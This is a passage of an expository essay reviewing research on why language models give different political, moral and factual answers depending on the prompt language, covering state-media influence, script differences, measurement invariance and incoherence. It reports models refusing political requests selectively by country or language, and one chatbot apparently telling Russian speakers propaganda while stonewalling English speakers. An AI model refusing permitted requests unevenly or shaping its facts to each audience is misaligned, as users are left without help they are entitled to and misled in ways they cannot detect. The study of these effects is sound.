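This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in other ways. For example, there is probably less text online in Turkmen than in Swedish, and a model that is weak in Turkmen might give vague, polite answers that a judge would count as favorable. To check for this, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern didn't appear, so it is specific to questions about the country where the language is spoken. For most models, the original pattern also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead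 of English as the comparison. These checks don't rule out that people in some of these countries really do think better of their governments.

### The same tests on newer models

The Chinese and English comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for the human judges in November 2023, and the newest model in the comparisons was GPT-4o. The researchers say in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the companies had essentially retired all these models by the time the paper came out in 2026. They therefore repeated the work on current models and published the results on a companion website.

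*Model Audit*, a part of the site, repeats the comparison of Chinese and English on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* repeats the comparison of 37 countries and finds the same relationship with press freedom.

The new results show that the gap has persisted across several generations of models, but they can't show whether it has grown or shrunk because the researchers changed the method. In the original study, a model's refusal went to the judge like any other response and usually lost to a real answer. The new version drops every question that a model refused in either language. This removes a distortion, but it may also remove some of the most sensitive questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score excludes 23.8% of the questions because the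 model refused them in one or both languages.

The memorization results have a similar problem. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases from memory. But the researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to four times as much as the old ones, and counted a match anywhere in the response. A longer response has more places for a match, so part of the increase may come from how the models were tested. It is safer to compare state phrases with ordinary web text within one model, and the models still complete the state phrases more often.

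### Simplified and traditional Chinese

English and Chinese differ in much more than the media systems of the places where they are used. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compared the two Chinese scripts, which keeps the language roughly fixed while the media system changes. People in mainland China mostly write in simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model can distinguish the scripts.

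In one example from the paper, the researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in northwest China. When they asked in simplified Chinese characters, it described the Uyghurs' farming, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When they asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, mass internment and genocide.

For the full test, they used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a subject. About 1,150 subjects were sensitive, including keywords censored on the Chinese internet and the names of political prisoners, and 491 were neutral nouns used as a control. They gave each prompt to seven American models ten times in each script between November 2024 and January 2025.

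They scored the answers in several ways. The most direct used a program they had trained to distinguish articles in Chinese Wikipedia from those in Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia that must follow censorship rules. On news articles outside its training data, the program correctly sorted 93% of those from Chinese state media and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Another program measured how strongly each answer expressed a positive or negative opinion, since censorship might leave a model with blander text.

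In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant difference in the direction that censorship would predict:

| Model | Simplified answers closer to censored text: sensitive subjects | Neutral nouns | Simplified answers less opinionated: sensitive subjects | Neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o Mini | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
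| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | No | No |

A difference that also appears for neutral nouns may have nothing to do with censorship. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models were closer to censored text only on sensitive subjects, and GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were less opinionated only on sensitive subjects. No model showed both patterns. For the two Claude models, the comparison with censored text gave the opposite result, since the program labeled many of their answers in traditional characters as censored and almost none of those in simplified characters.

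Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but they count generously, including any significant difference in refusals, whichever script had more. In total, the models refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones, and it is hard to see why mainland censorship would cause more refusals in traditional characters.

Text in the two scripts also differs in more than censorship, because Taiwan and Hong Kong have their own cultures and Chinese communities around the world use both scripts. Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Characterizing Bias* that differences between a model's answers in the two scripts may also come from how much training text it has in each and how it splits that text into tokens. The comparison could miss some state influence, since the scripted news in Waight and colleagues' experiment made Llama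 2 more favorable in traditional Chinese too. The comparison gives the censorship view moderate support for some models and little for others.

### Restrictions that follow the country

Unlike the tests described so far, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) varied the country asked about rather than the prompt language. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech on its platforms. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six developers, including Meta. It sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia.

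The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board asked for protest flyers, satirical limericks, yes-or-no opinions, and material that justified or depicted violence.

| Request | Refused, places without enforced restrictions (%) | Refused, places with enforced restrictions (%) |
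|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14 | 34 |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41 | 41 |
| Material justifying or depicting violence | 94 | 92 |

The Board's definition of refusal includes deflections, such as a limerick with no criticism in it or a two-sided answer to a yes-or-no question.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against President Trump and King Charles all five times the Board asked for each. It refused all five times for Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince, sometimes with the explanation that it didn't make such material about any political leader. A restriction can therefore affect someone who writes in English from a free country, and comparing answers across prompt languages would not detect it.

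Fortune (2026) presents this result as another form of the problem that Waight and colleagues describe, but the causes may be different. Many refusals mentioned danger to the people involved, and a flyer against the Thai king could put someone in prison. Training a model to avoid endangering users might produce this pattern even without any propaganda in the training text. The Board says it can't determine the cause and warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to it.

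The models' opinions don't look much like propaganda either. When the models answered, they were less likely to say users should support the restrictive governments, and one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, usually cited human rights in its reasoning. But they were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against those governments. Taiwan, a democracy with strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and limericks, which its own laws can't explain. Perhaps the models treat anything related to China as sensitive.

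### Opinions formed under censorship

Defenders of adaptation can object that many Chinese speakers may really think well of their government. If so, a model whose Chinese answers are more favorable represents them better than one that translates its English answers, and "correcting" it would impose the opinions of English speakers on everyone else.

One reply is that text from a censored press isn't a fair record of opinion, even where the government is popular. Suppose that 60 people in a town post on a website in support of the mayor and 40 post against him. The mayor deletes 30 of the critical posts and adds 50 favorable ones. The site now has 110 favorable posts and 10 critical ones, so a model trained on it would learn from text that is 92% favorable, although only 60% of the people who posted support him.

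Opinions that people sincerely hold are a harder case. Someone may approve of her government partly because she has never been able to read about its abuses. Her approval is then weak evidence of what she would think if she knew of them, and a model that repeats the official account leaves out information that might change her mind. The usual arguments for adaptation appeal to differences in standards, values or circumstances, not in information, and even Harman's relativism does not cover mistakes about the facts.

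The defenders can answer that everyone, including English speakers, forms opinions from an incomplete press, and that dismissing the views of more than a billion people as manufactured is condescending. This is a fair point about values, since a person can know that her government jails dissidents and still care more about order than about free speech. It is much less convincing about facts, because a user who asks about the Uyghurs and reads only about music and festivals doesn't learn about the camps, whatever her values are.

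Ahmed and colleagues also point out that the Chinese diaspora mostly reads Chinese-language news from outside the mainland, and that many of its members are political asylum seekers. A model that reproduces mainland censorship when it answers in Chinese would expose these people to the controls they had left behind. The researchers know of no study of how the diaspora uses chatbots, so nobody knows how often this happens.

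The experiments help a little to separate public opinion from state influence. In the pretraining study, scripted news shifted the answers more than general web text did, so the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese writing. But the study can't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state influence and how much from public opinion.

### Whether governments intend it

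Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive and that each result has other possible explanations, some of them harmless. They argue that state control of the press explains all six results together better than anything else. This is a reasonable way to argue when developers keep their training data secret. But the central claim about commercial models has not been tested directly, because nobody has compared a commercial model with a copy trained without state-controlled text.

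The gap between languages is also an imperfect measure of state influence. *Cross-Model Audit*, another part of the companion site, notes that a model favoring a government in every language will have only a small gap. A company could also remove the gap, for example by translating questions out of users' view, while leaving the state's text in the training data.

The studies do not show that any government set out to influence language models. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022 and were evidently written for Chinese newspaper readers. In Good Authority, the researchers say they have no evidence of past deliberate attempts, though they expect governments to try in the future if they aren't already.

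The same process can occur without censorship. Waight and colleagues ran a smaller test on childhood vaccination schedules, which differ by country, and concluded that public health authorities probably influence models too. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, words its main points consistently, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers outside one country, and a health ministry can meet these conditions as easily as a propaganda department can.

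## The view that the differences are incoherence

Suppose a model tells Hebrew speakers that an airstrike killed 13 people and tells Arabic speakers that it killed 20. At least one of these answers is false. Critics who call the differences incoherent argue from cases like this one. If two sentences mean the same thing, asserting one and denying the other is a contradiction, even when they are in different languages.

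A critic can charge the model with incoherence without knowing which answer is right or where the error came from. The charge is hardest to rebut on questions of historical fact. A relativist can deny that two opposed moral verdicts contradict each other, but can't make that reply when the model gives two different death tolls for the same event.

### Death counts for the same airstrikes

The example above roughly matches what Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) found on average in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*. They picked 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds at random from a database of armed conflicts. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died. They asked each question 50 times in each language, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the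 Turkish ones. A preprint, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), already reported a gap of 27% in August 2023, so they had made the first queries by then.

In the published version, the death counts were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points). In both conflicts, the count was lower in the attacker's language. The amount of training text in each language can't easily explain this, because Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

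These averages leave out the answers in which GPT-3.5 denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Such answers were about seven times as common in Hebrew as in Arabic, and they appeared in Turkish but never in Kurdish. Counting them as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50%. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurds, the model often described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. This seems to be a garbled account of the killing of 13 Turkish captives in 2021 by the PKK, a Kurdish militant group.

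GPT-3.5's death counts for Israeli strikes were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic, and the error was larger in Arabic. Steinert and Kazenwadel searched Arabic news from the days after each strike and found that its counts agreed with those in the database, which relies largely on international media. They think the model couldn't connect a minor strike with its own death toll, so it gave the toll of a more famous attack or a running total for the conflict. Text in the language of the people under attack probably contains more about the deadliest attacks, which would explain the larger error in Arabic.

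This result suggests that propaganda doesn't explain the whole gap, since the Arabic newspapers had printed the correct figures. Propaganda or self-censorship better explains the denials. The researchers found a Turkish news report that gave a number of deaths for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, so the model may have had almost nothing to learn from in Turkish.

The setup probably encouraged guessing. Steinert and Kazenwadel told the model that it was an expert in quantitative military history, because a more ordinary instruction had produced too many vague answers. Ordinary users might therefore have seen fewer invented numbers. But the answers also differed between languages when the researchers told the model to be a helpful adviser and simply asked what had happened. The Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the word "terrorist" appeared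 more than six times as often in the Hebrew answers.

They repeated the counting test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict and found gaps in the same direction. The check was small and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Answers about Putin and the war in Ukraine

Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, put political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English to ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard (renamed Gemini in 2024). Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine offered the information. Barmettler gives the refusal rates as 90% in Russian and 19% in English.

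Answering a question in English but refusing to answer it in Russian may be unfair to Russian speakers, but it isn't a contradiction. The refusals look more like a safety rule that Google's Bard applied mainly in one language. Urman and Makhortykh point out that Bard's behavior generally matched censorship guidelines that the Russian authorities had issued, according to leaked data from the Russian technology company Yandex. The match doesn't show that Google was following those guidelines, but it does show that a company's own caution can have much the same result as censorship.

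The false answers are better evidence of incoherence. The chatbots made false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer mistakes overall, but they too made more in Russian and Ukrainian. Russian propaganda might explain the extra errors in Russian, but it is a much less natural explanation for those in Ukrainian. Weaker knowledge in the two languages would explain the extra errors in both.

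A company can widen such a gap just by improving its product in English. *LLMs as information warriors?* (Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested twice how accurately three companies' chatbots handled disinformation about the war. By the second test, Perplexity's chatbot had improved in several languages, but Gemini had improved only in English and had become worse in languages with little training text.

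Not every difference in factual answers is incoherence. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, tested six chatbots on seven well-documented facts about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Euronews (2026) lists them as Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Yandex's Alice. In the Kyiv Independent, Samokhodskyi reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English (six out of seven in each case). He thinks this is deliberate, with silence for foreigners and disinformation for Russian speakers. Seven questions can't establish that, but if he is right, Alice's answers are dishonest rather than incoherent, since a liar can tell two audiences different things while knowing the truth.

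### Moral judgments of the same case

Critics extend the charge to moral judgments by appealing to universalizability, which the philosopher R. M. Hare made central to *Freedom and Reason* (1963). Under this principle, someone who judges one act wrong must also judge wrong any other act that is like it in every morally relevant respect. If I condemn my neighbor for breaking a promise but excuse my brother for breaking the same kind of promise, I have to identify a morally relevant difference between the cases, and the fact that he is my brother may not be one.

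Telling the paternity-test story in a different language doesn't change what the parents did. If the Chinese version suggests a Chinese family, whose members expect different things of one another, that difference might be relevant. But then the model should give the same verdict in English once the story says the family is Chinese.

Universalizability requires consistency but doesn't determine which verdict is correct. Two people can satisfy it while holding opposite principles, as long as each applies their own consistently. A model also violates it by changing its verdict when asked the same question twice in English, so a difference between languages is a separate fault only if it is larger than this ordinary variation.

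Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, describes two conversations he had with ChatGPT 5.2 in January 2026, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. Both were about an open letter that Ukrainian civic groups had published in May 2019, just after Volodymyr Zelensky became president. The letter listed "red lines" that the groups did not want him to cross, such as negotiating separately with Russia. In each conversation, Smirnov gave the model the English text and asked it to translate the letter, then analyze its political meaning, and then describe the signatories and their interests.

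The two conversations agreed on the facts. Both noted, for example, that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote and that no trade unions or business associations had signed. But they described the letter in very different terms, given here in Smirnov's English translations:

| | Asked in Russian | Asked in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| The people who signed | "quasi-elite" | "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
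| What they were doing | "ideological supervision" | "normative restraint from below" |
| The letter | "manifesto of limited sovereignty" | "political declaration of conditions of loyalty" |

The Russian answer also concluded that the letter's purpose was not to defend democracy. Smirnov says this language echoes Russian state media, which portray such groups as unelected agents of the West, while the Ukrainian answer uses the vocabulary of Western political science.

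He considers the reply that the model was properly adapting to its readers. That reply is hard to defend for this letter, because the letter's publisher issued it in Russian as well as Ukrainian and English. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and one who asked about the letter in Russian would have received an account that used the Kremlin's vocabulary.

But the two answers are more alike than the table suggests. The Ukrainian answer also said that the groups wanted to preserve their own role in politics and that the letter was not an ordinary appeal. One could consistently believe both that the groups were a useful check on the president and that nobody had elected them. The answers conflict mainly in what they emphasize and approve of, which is a matter of universalizability rather than logic.

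Smirnov's evidence is also thin, because he ran only one conversation per language and interpreted the results himself. *Stochastic lies* tested three chatbots with prompts based on Russian disinformation about the war and found that their answers varied substantially. Some of the contrast Smirnov found may therefore be chance, as he acknowledges. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* made a much broader comparison, in which models described a large number of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The same model gave different moral assessments in different languages, so the evidence for the general pattern isn't limited to one letter.

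### What kind of fault it is

People can also contradict themselves in two languages without being irrational. In "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines Pierre, a Frenchman who has heard wonderful things about a city called *Londres* and says in French that it is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbors without a dictionary, and says in English that London is not pretty. He doesn't know that *Londres* and London are the same city, so he never takes back what he said in French.

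Kripke shows that two plausible principles together imply that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. The first is that people believe what they sincerely say after thinking about it. The second is that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Pierre has made no mistake in logic, and he couldn't discover the problem by logic alone, because he lacks a piece of information. Kripke leaves open how to describe Pierre's beliefs.

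Pierre's contradiction is innocent because he can't translate both sentences, but a language model usually can. Steinert and Kazenwadel had GPT-3.5 translate their questions into each language before answering them, and ChatGPT 5.2 began both of Smirnov's conversations by translating the letter. A model may still be like Pierre in a few cases, for instance if a village has both a Turkish and a Kurdish name and the model doesn't recognize that they refer to the same place.

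David Lewis describes a closer parallel in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. He could have noticed the conflict without learning a translation or that two names referred to the same thing, but he never used all three beliefs at once. When he did notice it, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

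GPT-3.5's conflicting answers in Chinese and English about *hukou* and city schools fit this description fairly well. Each answer resembles what people write in its language, and the model presumably had both accounts available. A Chinese question may bring out one and an English question the other, just as different situations brought out different parts of Lewis's map.

One could test this by showing a model both of its answers and asking which is right. If it settled on one and kept to it in both languages, it would resemble Lewis. If it defended each answer in the language it was given in, even with the other in view, it would be harder to say that the model had any belief on the matter. Steinert and Kazenwadel's design couldn't reveal this, since they asked each question in a new session so that earlier answers wouldn't influence later ones. Even a model that corrected itself would normally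 do so only for that conversation, and the next user would get the same inconsistency, whereas Lewis presumably had to correct his beliefs only once.

The airstrike counts probably have a simpler explanation. GPT-3.5 may have had no reliable figure for a minor strike in any language, and so no separate beliefs to reconcile. If so, it guessed, and the language influenced the guess. The main fault would then be overconfidence, and it should have said in both languages that it didn't know.

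### Whether a model has views of its own

Perhaps a model has no beliefs and only continues a text in a suitable voice, so that a question in Russian gets the sort of answer that often follows such questions in Russian. If so, the model would not contradict itself by answering differently in another language, just as an actor doesn't contradict himself by playing a royalist in one play and a republican in another. Hare's requirement wouldn't apply either, because it limits what a single judge may say, and the two voices would not belong to one judge.

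Several researchers who study models' politics take a position close to this. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses when asked repeatedly. The paper treats these patterns as dependent on the role the model is playing and doesn't claim they are commitments that hold in every context. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that models' scores on a political questionnaire vary with the questionnaire's language, but warns against concluding that a model literally holds different beliefs in different languages.

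The reply works best for answers like those Smirnov collected, where the model seems to have picked up the style and attitudes of a body of text together. It works less well for the airstrikes, because a good imitation of an Arabic newspaper would have given the newspaper's figures, and GPT-3.5 gave higher ones. More importantly, someone who asks how many people died wants the number, not an imitation of how Hebrew or Arabic speakers discuss it.

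An instrument can be inconsistent without believing anything. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees Celsius and 50 degrees Fahrenheit at the same time is faulty, because 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Even if a model has no views, a critic can call the product unreliable rather than contradictory, which is a complaint about the company that sells it.

The company hasn't contradicted itself in the way a person would by making both statements, because it didn't write the answers, probably never saw them, and usually warns users that the model can make mistakes. But it offers the model under one name as a single assistant, and only the company can retrain it. Once a company knows that its product gives two death tolls for one airstrike, it is responsible for either fixing the problem or making the model's answers indicate uncertainty.

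The comparison with a thermometer is weaker for moral questions, which have no agreed quantity for the model to measure. A company could say that it offers different views on purpose, as a publisher prints both royalist and republican authors. But a publisher puts the authors' names on the covers, whereas a chatbot's users see one set of views and aren't told that people who write in another language get a different one.

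### Differences that users cannot see

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri develop this into an argument about accountability. A company serves speakers of many languages through the same product, but people who use it in one language don't normally see the answers it gives in another. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can discipline a company by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice, but neither works against a difference that customers don't know about.

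The company may also have little reason to look for the difference. Checking and correcting political answers costs money in each language, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that a company will spend more where regulators and researchers are watching. Regulators and researchers mostly examine answers in English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that users depend on outsiders to compare answers across languages, and that these comparisons are worthless unless the measurements mean the same thing in each language.

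They had no data on what companies spend, so this account of the incentives is untested. They also cite an experiment that doesn't fit it easily. Training a model's political answers on English data alone shifted them by almost the same amount in five Western European languages. If that were typical, work done for English speakers would benefit speakers of other languages too. But Gemini improved only in English, which suggests that the benefit doesn't always carry over. Bard's refusals in Russian suggest that a company may also handle a language it checks less carefully by having its model refuse more often, since a blanket refusal takes less work than a careful answer.

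Users who suspect a problem can ask the question in a second language and have the answer translated, but the answers themselves give them no reason to suspect one. Steinert makes this point in a University of Zurich announcement, which contrasts chatbots with traditional media and says that most users would find these biases difficult to detect.

The argument supports disclosure, but it doesn't show that any particular difference is a mistake. It applies just as well to an answer that a model has sensibly adapted to local customs, because users can't see that adaptation either. To disclose it, a model asked whether adult children must support their parents could say that people disagree about this and that its answer follows the more common view among speakers of the user's language. Users could then object or ask for the other view. Disclosure alone would help much less with a death toll,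 because a user who learned that the Arabic count was higher would still not know how many people had died.

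## The view that many of the differences come from the tests

Some researchers think that many of the reported differences come from the tests. A typical test gives a model a political questionnaire in two languages and compares the scores. The scores can differ even when the model's position doesn't, because a translation can change what a statement means, and a model may react to an incidental choice of words or to the order of the answer options. A different questionnaire might show no gap.

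### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way for everyone who takes it. Two people with the same views then get the same score, whichever language version they fill in. Without invariance, a difference in scores could come from the respondents' views, the questionnaire, or both.

A political test might ask a model whether it agrees that "The country needs a more liberal government." In American English, a liberal government is usually one on the left, with more welfare and higher taxes on the rich. In French, *libéral* more often refers to free markets and a smaller state. Someone who wants more welfare should therefore agree with the English statement and disagree with a word-for-word French translation. If a model does the same, and the scorer counts agreement as left-wing in both languages, the model will seem more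 right-wing in French even though its view is the same. The word's political meaning can vary even within English. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, sort political statements by issue, and they class "liberal society" as a left-wing cause and "liberal economic policy" as a right-wing one.

Translations also contain mistakes. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from widely used tests of knowledge and maths. In a Slovenian history question, "without resolve" became "with decision". A Romanian maths problem changed pounds to kilograms but kept the same prices. Mistakes like these could also reverse the meaning of a political statement. Machine translation may also work better for some political views than for others. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual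 LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had language models translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. The models translated speeches from the large parties of the left and right better than those from outsider parties, so a machine-translated questionnaire may distort radical statements more than moderate ones.

Even with a perfect translation, the wording of a question can affect the answer. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reviews research showing that a model may answer differently when asked "do you disagree or agree" instead of "do you agree or disagree".

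Models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. A person who agrees that taxes should rise will normally disagree that they should fall. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agreed more with statements worded in one direction tended to agree less with statements worded in the opposite direction (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), whereas models that agreed more with the first kind also tended to agree more with the second (0.61 to 0.81). If a model agrees more readily in French than in English, that alone could change its political score.

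Researchers disagree about whether to require full measurement invariance. Didenko and colleagues note that the political scientist Christian Welzel and others consider it an excessive demand, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Welzel's index of values, which researchers have long used to compare countries, isn't fully invariant among people. Good surveys of people also miss this standard, so it would be unreasonable to reject every comparison between languages for missing it. But a tester can at least check how much the result depends on the version of the questionnaire.

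### Five models in three languages

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes this check. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the Political Compass, a popular online test with 62 statements, one of which is "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". The respondent chooses one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each answer carries a weight:

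economic score = sum of the weights on 18 economic statements ÷ 8 + 0.38

social score = sum of the weights on 43 social statements ÷ 19.5 + 2.41

The remaining statement counts toward neither score. The economic scale runs from −10 (left-wing) to 10 (right-wing), and the social scale runs from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, using the official version of the test in each language. They submitted each statement separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and ran the whole questionnaire four times at a temperature of 0.5.

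All five models scored as left-wing in all three languages, and only GPT-3.5 in French fell outside the libertarian half of the social scale. But GPT-3.5's economic score rose from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while GPT-5.2's fell from −5.7 to −7.4 and Qwen's barely changed. Neither French nor Spanish shifted every model in the same direction.

To check whether a shift depended on a few statements, Levy Yeyati and colleagues randomly resampled the statements 10,000 times, leaving some out and counting others more than once, and recalculated the shift each time. They did this for 30 shifts (five models, two scales and three pairs of languages). In 13 of them, the middle 90% of the recalculated values all had the same sign. These shifts are called robust below. The clearest of these were also more than twice their typical variation between the four runs.

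The paper's most striking result is that the order of the models changed with the language. The five models form ten pairs, with one model to the right of the other in each. When the researchers switched from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs reversed on each scale. If the order in French were unrelated to the order in English, five pairs would reverse on average, so someone who ranked these models in English would know almost nothing about their ranking in French.

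The reversals are less serious than they sound, because the models' scores were already close together. On the economic scale, two models were on average 0.58 points apart in English, and switching to Spanish moved a model by 0.80 points on average. The three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of one another in English, so small shifts are enough to reorder them. A single model can also cause several reversals. Mistral Large was the furthest right of the five in English and the furthest left in Spanish, while the other four kept their order, so it accounts for all four economic reversals in Spanish.

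### What survives a new translation

The official translations could have caused these shifts, so the researchers had the translation program DeepL produce new Spanish and French versions from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. The researchers then paraphrased the statements in all three languages by having DeepL translate each one into German and back. The table shows two of the comparisons. A positive number means the model scored further right, or more authoritarian, than it did in English.

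| | Spanish minus English, economic: official | New translation | Paraphrase | French minus English, social: official | New translation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |

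With the new translations, 12 of the 13 robust shifts kept their sign and remained robust. Three or four of the ten pairs of models reversed under both the official and the new version of a language, which is a safer figure than four or five. The researchers also found ten statements whose meaning had changed in the official Spanish version. Dropping them did not change the sign of any robust shift between Spanish and English. Errors specific to the official translations therefore can't explain most of the pattern.

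The paraphrases changed the results more. GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, and the other four models now moved clearly to the left, though only Mistral had done so before. Each shift is the difference between a model's Spanish and English scores, so a change in either score can change it. In English alone, the paraphrase moved four models' economic scores to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, which is more than the official Spanish version had moved the average model. Much of the new leftward shift in Spanish therefore seems to come from the rightward move in the English scores.

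The French shifts on the social scale kept their sign in every version for all five models. They were mostly larger to begin with, so rewording was less likely to reverse them.

These checks have weaknesses. DeepL made both the new translations and the paraphrases from the same English statements, so if a statement has no good French equivalent, every version may distort it in the same way. Going through German may have changed the meaning of some statements as well as their wording. The researchers also collected the answers to the paraphrases in separate sessions, so they don't attribute the changes within English to wording alone.

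Finally, they tried a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. The models' scores again differed between languages, but often differently than on the first test. GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral moved to the economic left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right. Only Mistral's shift was robust and in the same direction on both tests. The claim that "GPT-3.5 is more right-wing in Spanish" therefore describes only how it answers one version of one questionnaire.

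### Why other studies disagree

Other researchers disagree widely about how much language matters. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, and Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, report that it has a strong influence. Weeber and colleagues found few differences between languages, and Didenko and colleagues found that the scores change a little but the models stay in nearly the same order.

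| Study | Models | Languages | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helwe and colleagues | 15 | 33 | Political Compass, machine-translated | Large differences |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 7 | 14 | Political Compass, official translations | Large differences, especially in bigger models |
| Weeber and colleagues | 6, chosen from 15 | 5 | 239 statements from European voting-advice sites | Few differences |
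| Didenko and colleagues | 11 | 2 | 224 scenarios about values | Small shifts, similar order |

The choice of languages explains part of this. Weeber and colleagues used English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, which all have plenty of training text, most of it from Western countries. Gurgurov and colleagues included Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian, and those were the languages in which larger models either didn't move toward the libertarian left or moved away from it. Weeber and colleagues say their result might not hold for Chinese or Arabic.

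Helwe and colleagues found that changing the prompt language scattered a model's scores about two and a half times as widely as telling the model to answer as someone of another nationality. Translation probably explains part of this result, which seems to conflict with the studies of Chinese and English in which naming the country mattered more than the language. Assigning a nationality leaves the test statements unchanged, but changing the language also introduces a new machine translation with its own errors. Their design can't separate the effect of those errors from the effect of the language.

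Neither explanation accounts for the disagreement between Weeber and colleagues and Levy Yeyati and colleagues, since English, Spanish and French were among the five languages in which Weeber and colleagues found little difference. Both teams tested a version of GPT-3.5. On the Political Compass, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues used, its score was almost five points further to the economic right in French. On the voting-advice statements that Weeber and colleagues used, its answers differed significantly between the five languages on at most two of eight policy issues. The two versions may not have been identical, but the questions and the method are more likely causes of the disagreement.

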